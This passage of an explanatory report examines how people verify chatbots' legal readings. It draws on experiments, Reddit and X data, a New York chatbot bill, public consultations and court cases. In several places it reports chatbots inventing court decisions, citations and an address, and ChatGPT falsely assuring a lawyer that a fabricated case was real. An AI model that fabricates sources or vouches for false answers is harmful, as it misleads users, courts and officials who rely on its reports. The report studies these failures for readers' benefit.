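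People describe their own habits more generously. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US chatbot users, and 94.7% said they verify a chatbot's answers some, but not all, of the time. Both findings can be true, since a person who checks one answer in ten does verify sometimes. Together they mean that a posted reading with a citation has probably not been checked by the person who posted it, or by most of the people who replied.

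### What real sources do for readers

Citations did help in an experiment where they were real and relevant. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. Each answer included an explanation, three links to relevant pages, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the chatbot.

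| Added to the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw only an answer agreed more with the wrong ones. Explanations raised agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which improved discrimination, though only to about 5 points.

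Links alone would not always be the best choice, because making readers warier can do harm when the chatbot is usually correct. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, those who saw only links would end up right about 69% of the time, those who saw only an explanation 72%, and those who saw both 74%.

Links also made people more confident in their final answers. When the chatbot was wrong, links made people less likely to adopt its answer but still raised their confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though only 32% answered correctly.

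Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When the chatbot was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37% of the time if they clicked a link, compared with 24% if they had links but did not click. People chose whether to click, so careful participants may account for part of that gap. Most answers given after a click were still wrong, although the pages generally contained accurate information. Readers may not have found the relevant sentence or understood it.

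### How often the citation supports the sentence

Kim and colleagues' result depends on links that are real and relevant, which chatbots do not always supply. In the best-known measurement, from 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check the citations of four AI search engines. They found that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied, but only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so neither figure is a good estimate for a 2026 model.

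Newer studies mostly don't measure how often a source supports the sentence that cites it. Ouyang and Narechania scored 1,517 references from nine chatbots in July 2025, and the chatbots' average accuracy scores ranged from 2.27 to 3.25 out of 4. Those scores reflect the quality of the source and count dead links as inaccurate. On Legal Research Bench, few answers failed only because of a bad link, but that test gave models hours and specialist tools. There seems to be no good current estimate of how often an ordinary chatbot's citations support its answers to ordinary questions, so readers have to open a source to check whether it supports the claim.

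### From a section number to the rule that governs

None of these experiments measured how people react to a citation of a statute. A section number may well persuade more than a web link, because it looks precise and official and is easy to look up. Looking it up catches some errors, such as invented sections and some misplaced paragraph numbers, but it does not show whether a rule elsewhere changes the result. Misplaced paragraph numbers were common even among systems that found the right article of the AI Act.

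Suppose that in December 2026 a warehouse worker posts: "Our employer uses AI software to score our performance and never told us. ChatGPT says that's illegal under Article 26(7) of the AI Act."

Article 26(7) exists and supports the claim. It requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at the workplace. Many readers would check no further and conclude that the worker is right.

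The next question is whether the software is "high-risk", a term Article 26 does not define. Article 6(2) applies it to the systems listed in Annex III, and point 4 of that list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so the provisions checked so far support the worker's case.

The employer might argue that its software merely prepares figures for managers and so falls under the exception for narrow tasks in Article 6(3). But that exception never covers a system that profiles people. The AI Act takes its definition of profiling from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, where Article 4(4) includes automated evaluation of a person's performance at work. The exception therefore does not apply, and the worker still seems to be right.

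The date reverses the answer because the amended Article 113(c) postpones Section 3 of Chapter III, which includes Article 26. In December 2026, the employer therefore has no duty under Article 26(7) yet. Even after the postponed date, Article 111(2) may exempt software that was already in use.

The worker could have a good complaint despite the wrong citation, because the employer may have broken another law. The GDPR requires an employer to tell workers how it uses their personal data, and national labour law may require it to consult the workforce.

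This check required reading at least six other provisions in two laws, none of which is mentioned in Article 26(7). A sceptic who looked up only the cited paragraph would have come away more convinced of a wrong reading. Each further step in checking can raise confidence more than the one before. In the earlier example, a chatbot was right 90% of the time, and finding that its source existed raised a reader's confidence only to about 91%. If the source's text then supports the claim in 98% of the right readings and 60% of the wrong ones, confidence should rise to about 94%. If a search for exceptions and dates then finds no problem in 95% of the remaining right readings and 20% of the remaining wrong ones, it should rise to about 99%. The percentages are only illustrative, and the last step assumes a reader who knows where exceptions tend to be.

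### Quoted passages and AI explanations

A chatbot, or the person quoting it, could make an answer easier to check by changing what appears beside it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), described above, 162 people judged AI-generated facts about news articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. The rates below, for the three kinds of support, are rough estimates based on the published averages for accuracy and acceptance.

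| Shown beside the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Time per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 46 seconds |
| Three quoted passages | 84% | 19% | 33 seconds |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 25 seconds |

People with the passages accepted fewer wrong answers than people with the article, but also fewer right ones, so their discrimination was about the same (65 points). Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers that the passages did not fully confirm. With the AI explanation, discrimination fell to 39 points because people accepted most of the wrong answers.

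The design partly explains that failure. The researchers told the model to justify the answer, whether it was right or wrong, and told participants that a different AI would check it. Despite its instructions, the model sometimes explained that the answer was wrong. A neutral explanation might have done less harm, but people in a dispute often ask a chatbot for this kind of justification.

For simple facts, such as where a study took place, the type of support made little difference. For lists and summaries, people did best with the full article, and significantly better than with the AI explanation. A legal reading with several conditions is more like a summary than a simple fact, so a few quoted sentences may not be enough.

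### Labels for confidence and sources

In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 77% of people thought it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about a legal matter, nearly as many as for health (79%). Some of the researchers worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot. The team then tested labels on 5,151 US adults, each of whom saw a screenshot of one answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Half of the answers were wrong. One recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another calculated acceleration by multiplying force by mass instead of dividing.

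Some screenshots had a label, which showed high or low confidence, a percentage, source icons, or a statement, for example that experts agree. Others had no label. The labels made only small differences, and often none compared with the unlabelled answers.

People rated right answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.62, so they could barely tell them apart. Ratings differed by the same amount between answers labeled high-confidence (3.77) and low-confidence (3.62). The researchers had assigned these labels regardless of whether the answer was right, so the labels could not help readers judge accuracy. A chatbot whose stated confidence matched its accuracy might help readers more, though the Indian contract-law test suggests that some consumer chatbots are far from that.

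Once people learned whether the answer was right, the labels stopped mattering. Trust fell by 1.4 points on the five-point scale when the answer turned out to be wrong and rose by 0.5 when it turned out to be right. Trust dropped more after a high-confidence label than after a low-confidence one. In a legal dispute, though, most readers never learn whether the answer was right.

People also disagree about what a confidence label means. Of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed, some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so she would not need to. Someone who reads "85% confident" under a legal answer that way will check it less than they should.

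Li and Aral tested coloured highlighting that marks the model's confidence in different parts of an answer. It lowered trust and willingness to share, even when some of the text was marked as high-confidence. Participants with and without highlighting saw the same answers, so the result shows that highlighting made people more cautious but doesn't show that it improved their judgment. A warning should lower trust, but a short explanation of how AI search works had no effect on average and raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

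People do notice when an answer contradicts itself. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the wrong answers came with explanations that undermined them. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with such answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations.

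Quoting a statute beside a chatbot's reading could expose the same kind of contradiction, but only if the quotation includes the part that contradicts the reading. In the warehouse example, Article 26(7) agrees with the worker's claim. A more useful display would put the definition, the exceptions and the start date next to the quoted paragraph. STARA already gives its model the definitions and cross-references, but nobody seems to have tested the effect of showing them to lay readers.

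## Records of real disputes: forums, social media, consultations and courts

Forum threads, posts on X and court decisions show how people use a chatbot's reading of a law and whether anyone checks it. They rarely show how often the readings were right, because nobody fixed the correct answers in advance. They also can't show that a reading changed anyone's mind, because nobody assigned people to right or wrong readings, included a control group, or measured beliefs before and after. People choose what to put on record, so these sources miss anyone who follows bad advice and never finds out.

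### People who took a chatbot's legal advice

Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 first-hand reports on Reddit from people who had used a chatbot in their own legal matters. They searched three legal forums and three forums about AI tools for posts from January 2023 to January 2026 containing words such as "lawyer" or "lawsuit", and found 10,289. A language model picked out the posts that seemed to describe real use, and two of the researchers checked its choices. The study excluded news, opinions, hypothetical cases and deleted posts.

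Nine in ten of the accounts involved ChatGPT. In 77.1% of them the chatbot drafted a document, such as a demand letter or a court filing, and in 40.5% it did legal research. The most common subjects were debt and consumer disputes, family matters and housing.

Only 17.3% of the posters, about 27 people, reported checking the advice independently, for example against an official source or with a professional. In 9.8% of the accounts, the poster had asked several chatbots the same question and compared the answers. One poster described making the models "argue with each other". In a separate count, 19.6% had asked Reddit users to assess the chatbot's work while there was still time to change course.

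Comparing chatbots can show that an answer varies at random, but it cannot reveal a mistake that most of them share, like those on the two questions they most often got wrong in the AI Act test.

The 17.3% is a minimum, because some people may check an answer without mentioning it. If one in four of those who reported no check had made one, the true figure would be 38%. The gap matters less to readers of a post, who can't tell an unreported check from no check.

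The accounts also can't show how well the advice worked. Owens and colleagues report about 20 good outcomes for every bad one, but their own breakdown by type of opponent adds up to 53 good and 5 bad, or about 11 to 1. Both ratios probably overstate the chatbots' success, because people like to tell success stories, some posts may have been advertising, and people whose cases went badly have a reason to delete their posts.

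In one account, a landlord waived a fee a few minutes after receiving a chatbot-written letter in legal style that cited the law. The landlord can hardly have researched the law in that time, so the waiver is not evidence that the chatbot had read the law correctly. Several other posters thought the formal style had made a landlord or employer take them seriously for the first time.

Opponents with lawyers may be harder to persuade. Posters reported a good outcome in 50.0% of 18 accounts of disputes with a person who had no lawyer, and in 25.8% of 31 accounts of disputes with a person who had one. With so few accounts, the difference could be due to chance, and people with lawyers may also have stronger cases.

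Some mistakes came to light only when the poster was about to act on them. One person nearly failed to serve papers on a defendant because the chatbot had invented the court's address. Another was facing eviction when ChatGPT wrongly counted caregiver grants as income. A lawyer reported that GPT-4 had made up nine of the ten cases cited in a motion.

In 2023 the Czech legal group Frank Bold let the public ask GPT-4 legal questions, and Kuk and Harasta (2025) analysed 3,847 of them in *LLMs & Legal Aid*. About 70% contained no facts about the person's situation, although 35% asked what to do rather than what the law was. These shares are rough because GPT-4o sorted the questions and nobody checked the results. The service took one question at a time, so the model could not ask for the missing facts.

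### How legal and technology forums replied

The 153 posts drew 5,341 reactions, 4,993 of them from people rather than bots or moderators. A language model sorted these by attitude, and its labels matched those of two doctoral researchers in law fairly well (agreement of 0.74, where 1 is perfect).

| Share of human reactions | Legal forums | Technology forums |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed the substance | 65.9% | 11.3% |
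| Supportive | 1.5% | 12.3% |
| Sceptical | 9.7% | 8.5% |
| Asked whether the post was genuine | 0.4% | 8.1% |
| Off the subject | 9.7% | 33.0% |

People on legal forums mostly discussed the legal problem. On technology forums, a third of the reactions were off topic, and people who questioned a post were almost as likely to ask whether the story was true as whether the advice was sound.

Posts on the technology forums also drew far more reactions. Owens and colleagues report an average of 38.4 per post there and 2.5 on the legal forums. Their other counts imply about nine for the legal forums, but the gap is large either way. The 20 most discussed posts drew 82.5% of all reactions. A chatbot's reading therefore gets a small amount of legal scrutiny on a legal forum, or a lot of attention but little discussion of the law on a technology forum.

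The ratio of supportive to sceptical reactions rose from 0.77 in 2023 to 1.83 in 2025 and early 2026. Chatbots improved in those years, so people may have been responding reasonably to better answers, but few of them could have known how accurate the answers were.

### Asking Grok who is right

On X, people can bring a chatbot into a public argument by tagging it. *@Grok Is This True?* counted 1.67 million requests in English, made between February and September 2025, for Grok or Perplexity to check a post. These were 7.6% of everything people asked the two chatbots on the site, and most concerned politics, economics and current events.

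*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 requests to Grok from its first three months as a public participant on X. Users asked Grok to verify something in 17.8% of these requests. Another 12.5% were part of a debate, such as "Who is right?" or requests for supporting arguments. About 77% of the users tried Grok only once. Debate accounted for 18.6% of requests from returning users, compared with 10.3% from one-time users.

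Neither study separates out questions about what a law says. *Fact-check?* comes closest. It used keywords to assign subjects to 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. About 15% concerned politics and government and 5.5% concerned crime, law and safety, though the keywords left 41% of the posts without a subject.

Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4% true, so a reply asking "is this true?" is hardly evidence that a post is false. In a sample of these posts, Perplexity's model gave the same verdict on 84.2% of those Grok rated true and 79.8% of those Grok rated false.

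Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named or linked to a source. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% offered no support. If its answers about laws follow the same pattern, about seven in ten of them give readers no section number to check.

As described above, Grok matched professional fact-checkers almost as often as they matched one another, and in an experiment, reading its answers made people's beliefs more accurate. But most of its replies reach few people, and the median reply in the 2025 sample had 44 views and no likes. An answer reaches more people when a participant shares a screenshot of it, and participants choose which answers to share.

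They can also choose among chatbots. On posts that both Grok and Perplexity had rated, the ratings matched 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one chatbot rated the claim true and the other rated it false. Republicans were more likely to ask Grok, and Democrats to ask Perplexity.

The Quint, an Indian news site, followed one such argument over a comparison of two Indian states based on a national education survey. One user asked Grok about the claim and another asked Perplexity, and both chatbots endorsed it. A third user then asked Perplexity a different question and got a different answer. A fourth gave it more context and was told that the comparison could mislead. Readers could follow these changes only because all the questions were public.

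Grok's answers can also change from one occasion to the next. In May 2025, the White House press secretary said that the tax and spending bill H.R. 1, the "One Big Beautiful Bill", would not add to the deficit. When a user asked Grok, it estimated that the bill would add $3.3 trillion to $5.3 trillion over ten years, according to Latin Times. Days later, Grok replied to a post from the House Rules Committee with a range of $2.3 trillion to $3.1 trillion, Mediaite reported. Both ranges contradict the Republican claim, but they don't overlap. Each could be defensible, because forecasts differ in whether they include interest and whether they assume that temporary tax cuts will continue. Quoting only one range would have made the estimate look more certain than it was.

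Chatbots may also be displacing human checkers. On X, volunteers write corrections called Community Notes, which appear under a post once raters who usually disagree find them helpful. According to Indicator, a site that covers online deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that fewer people requested, wrote and rated notes in the three months after Grok's launch than expected from earlier trends. Other changes at X could have contributed, and Bobek and colleagues found that the number of Grok requests under a post did not predict whether it received a note.

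### A New York bill on chatbots

An argument over a New York bill is an unusually well-documented dispute about what a legal text means. Senate Bill S7263, introduced by Democratic state senator Kristen Gonzalez, would make companies liable for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers. In 2026 a post on X described the bill as a ban on AI answering questions related to those professions, and several prominent commentators on AI repeated the claim as an example of bad lawmaking.

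A participant in an online forum replied that the post was false and shared GPT-5.4's reading of the bill. The model quoted the main clause accurately and concluded that the bill was much narrower than a blanket ban, since it targeted impersonation and unauthorised practice, not every answer that touched on medicine or law.

The conclusion is half right. As the law firm Dechert quotes it, the original bill would have barred a chatbot from providing "any substantive response, information, or advice" that licensing laws already forbid unlicensed people to give. The bill would still have allowed general information, but the clause covered much more than impersonation. It depended on other New York laws. Section 6512 of the state's Education Law makes it a crime to practise a licensed profession without a licence, and section 6513 separately covers using a professional title. A chatbot that diagnosed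 an illness without claiming to be a doctor might therefore have been covered.

The word "impersonating" came from the bill's title and from official summaries, which the model also cited. A reader who checked the quotations would have found them genuine. To see the problem, the reader would have had to compare the title with the clause and then follow the clause's reference to the Education Law.

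One participant in the thread argued that substantive medical advice is exactly what unlicensed people may not give. Another pointed out that the model had refuted a claim about "all" questions, which the original post had not made. A third thought that free-speech protections would lead courts to read the bill narrowly. The person who had posted the model's reading admitted to not having read the whole bill and largely accepted the criticism, but later withdrew that concession.

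Professionals also disagreed about the New York chatbot bill. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), Gonzalez presented her bill as a rule against impersonation and said chatbots could still give general advice if they did not present it as coming from a licensed professional. *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), a Bloomberg Government commentary, argued that the bill went far beyond impersonation and left courts to guess what it prohibited. By the standard that Taranukhin and Shwartz propose, the best reading would have reported this disagreement instead of declaring one side wrong.

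The amended version of the bill, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), forbids a company to knowingly let its chatbot "impersonate an actual or fictitious practitioner". GPT-5.4's reading was doubtful when it appeared, but it fairly describes the new clause. The original bill let users sue. The amended one leaves lawsuits to the state's attorney general, though its title still refers to liability for damages. In both versions, a company can't escape liability just by telling users that they are talking to a machine.

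The bill went to the Senate's Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), and Gonzalez introduced a nearly identical bill in August. Anyone who finds the argument online must now work out which version each participant was reading.

### The "Big Beautiful Bill"

In a left-wing example, nobody could check the reading in this way. *What ChatGPT Reportedly Thinks Of H.R.1* (Barr, June 2025) reprinted a text that a woman had attributed to ChatGPT in a video. The text called the bill a deliberate attack on democracy and a "dress rehearsal for autocracy". Barr, a contributing editor of the health magazine *POZ*, loved the writing but wondered whether it really came from ChatGPT and whether the chatbot might have malfunctioned.

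The text is several hundred words long and cites no section of a bill of more than 1,000 pages. Some of its claims have a basis, such as that the bill tightened work requirements for food assistance. Others are too sweeping, such as that every chapter centralises power, weakens regulators, removes civil protections or burdens the vulnerable. The bill's temporary tax deduction for tips does none of these things.

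The text also leaves out one of the provisions that would have best supported its case. Section 70302 of the House-passed bill would have limited courts' power to enforce contempt rulings in cases where the judge had not required a financial security. A reading that cited this section would have been specific and checkable, but it would have gone out of date within weeks because the section was not in the version that became law.

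People also misread the bill without a chatbot's help. Social media users claimed that it let President Trump delay or cancel elections, but The Republic's fact check, *Trump’s ‘Big Beautiful Bill’ does not let him delay or cancel elections*, found no such provision. NewsGuard's *What’s Really in the ‘Big Beautiful Bill’?* also rejects a claim that misrepresented an estimate about migrants and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Undocumented immigrants were already ineligible for federally funded Medicaid.

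In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had built an AI tool to find federal regulations that no statute required, with the aim of removing about half of all federal regulations. A housing department employee told the paper that the tool sometimes wrongly marked regulations as inconsistent with the law. In this case a specialist checked the tool's readings before the government acted on them, but the public would have seen only the result.

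### Comments sent to officials

When a government consults the public on a rule or a building project, officials have to read what people send. US agencies must also respond to significant comments on a proposed regulation. Chatbots let people write such comments with much less effort, but checking them takes officials as much effort as before.

In an early test in 2019, Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a weak language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the government received. People shown a sample did no better than guessing at telling them from comments by humans. Weiss then told the officials and withdrew the comments. Because they gave opinions about the plan rather than readings of a law, the test shows how easily such comments pass as human, but not how accurate they are.

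A British planning lawyer told *The Guardian* in 2025 that his firm had seen AI-written objections to planning applications citing cases and appeals that did not exist. Local councillors, who often decide these applications, may have no legal training and little time, so they depend on council staff or the developer's lawyers to notice the errors.

Moon (2026), in *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*, relays a *Politico* report that lawmakers are swamping the US House's Office of Legislative Counsel with error-riddled, AI-written bills. The office's lawyers, who help members of Congress draft legislation, can correct mistakes before a bill goes any further, but this takes time from their other work.

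None of these records gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many comments people write with a chatbot, and comments with a correct reading of the law attract no attention.

### Rules against pasting chatbot answers

Some online communities have decided that checking chatbot answers takes too much work. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, days after the chatbot's release. The moderators said the answers were often wrong, usually looked as if they might be right, and were very easy to produce. Users had posted thousands of them, and finding the mistakes in each one took a reader with some expertise.

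English Wikipedia lets editors strike out or hide discussion comments that a chatbot obviously wrote. Since August 2025 its administrators have also been able to delete an article quickly if it shows signs that nobody reviewed the AI's text, such as references that do not exist. Supporters of the deletion rule argued, much as Stack Overflow did, that a page takes seconds to generate but volunteers may need hours to check it.

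These rules could make sense even if nine in ten chatbot readings were right. Suppose a volunteer needs 20 minutes to check a legal reading that someone pasted in 20 seconds. One person could then keep 60 volunteers busy. But a ban also removes the correct readings, and its effect on accuracy depends on what people post instead. Many would post their own guess.

Bans are also hard to enforce against people who rewrite the answer in their own words. Those who disclose that they used a chatbot, as Steger did, are the easiest to catch and to check. To keep the useful readings, a community could ask posters to include the prompt and the quoted provision with the answer, which would shift some of the checking back to them.

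### Courts

In court, the opposing side has a reason to check legal claims for mistakes, and a judge decides. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawyers filed a document in a New York federal court on 1 March 2023 that cited several decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had said yes. Two weeks later the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find the cases. In June the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and dismissed the passenger's claim because it had been filed too late.

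People without lawyers make the same mistake, and courts may treat them more leniently. In *Harber v HMRC*, decided in December 2023, a woman appealing against a British tax penalty gave the tribunal summaries of nine decisions in which taxpayers had won, none of which was genuine. The tribunal accepted that she did not know they were fake or how to check them. She lost the appeal, but the tribunal did not punish her for the citations.

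Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions like these. By mid-October 2026 it listed 2,199 cases in which a court or tribunal had dealt with material that an AI had made up, typically a citation. This total can't give an error rate, although many articles treat it as a measure of how unreliable chatbots are in law. It counts only detected errors, and nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. The 2,199 cases would be about 2% of 100,000 such filings, but about 0.02% of ten million.

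The database's count of errors is also incomplete. It includes a case only if someone notices the invented material and a judge mentions it in a decision that Charlotin or a contributor finds. It misses cases that settle before a decision and those in which the judge ignores a bad citation. The total may rise because chatbots are making more mistakes, more people are using them, or courts are checking more carefully.

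The database is also weakest on the errors that matter most for newer models. A fabricated case is easy to recognise as a machine's work, but if a litigant cites a real statute and misses the exception, the judge rejects the argument like any other and nobody records that a chatbot was involved. Such errors far outnumbered bad links on Legal Research Bench, so the database probably captures a small and shrinking part of the problem.

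According to research cited by Escher and colleagues, the number of people who go to US federal civil court without a lawyer has risen more than 50% above earlier averages since ChatGPT appeared. The timing is consistent with chatbots causing the increase but does not prove it. Escher and colleagues also cite evidence that litigants who draft their court documents with AI have worse outcomes.

Outcomes may be worse because chatbots make it easier to bring weak claims, even if they harm no one's case. Suppose 100 people sue without a chatbot and 20 of them win. If a chatbot helps 5 more of them win and leads another 60 people to sue, of whom only 3 win, the share of winners falls from 20% to 17.5% although more people have won. But the 57 additional people who lost have spent time and money, and so have the people they sued. Finding out whether chatbots harm cases or bring in weaker ones would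 require comparing claims of similar strength, which is difficult because strong claims are also more likely to attract a lawyer.

Opponents of litigants who use chatbots have begun to ask who should pay the resulting costs. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer argues that ChatGPT practised law without a licence by advising a woman who had a claim against the insurer and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person. When judges consult a chatbot themselves, as Newsom did, only a higher court or the public is left to check them.

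### Who checks, how soon, and what an error costs

| Setting | Who checks | How soon | Cost of an error to the person who cited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument on X | Other users, or another chatbot | Minutes for a chatbot, hours for a Community Note, if one appears | Usually some embarrassment |
| Legal forum on Reddit | Volunteers, some of them lawyers | Before acting, if the person asks in time | Little, if someone catches it |
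| Letter to a landlord or employer | The recipient, or their lawyer | Days, or never | A weaker position, or nothing |
| Debate over a bill | Opponents, journalists, law firms | Days or weeks | Some credibility |
| Public consultation | Officials and the other side's lawyers | Weeks or months | The comment carries less weight |
| Court | The opponent, then the judge | Weeks | A lost argument, a fine or the case |

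In the early 2026 sample of X posts, Grok typically replied within a minute, while human checks were slow and rare. Only 3.3% of the posts had a visible Community Note when the researchers collected the data, and the median note first appeared 7.3 hours after someone had asked Grok. When someone posts a wrong reading on X, the argument is probably over long before a human corrects it.

Courts check chatbot answers most reliably and penalize errors most heavily, which gives litigants a reason to verify an answer before filing. But a fine comes after the filing, and it can deter only people who know that chatbots invent cases. A judge who names the invented cases at least tells the litigant what was wrong, and most people who act on bad legal advice never get that feedback.

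Letters to landlords get the least checking of any setting, and they are probably one of the most common uses, given how many of the Reddit accounts involved drafting. Nobody has to publish the letter, the recipient may find it cheaper to give in than to hire a lawyer, and a mistake may never come to light. The sender may then use the same chatbot, with more confidence, in a dispute where the other side does have a lawyer.
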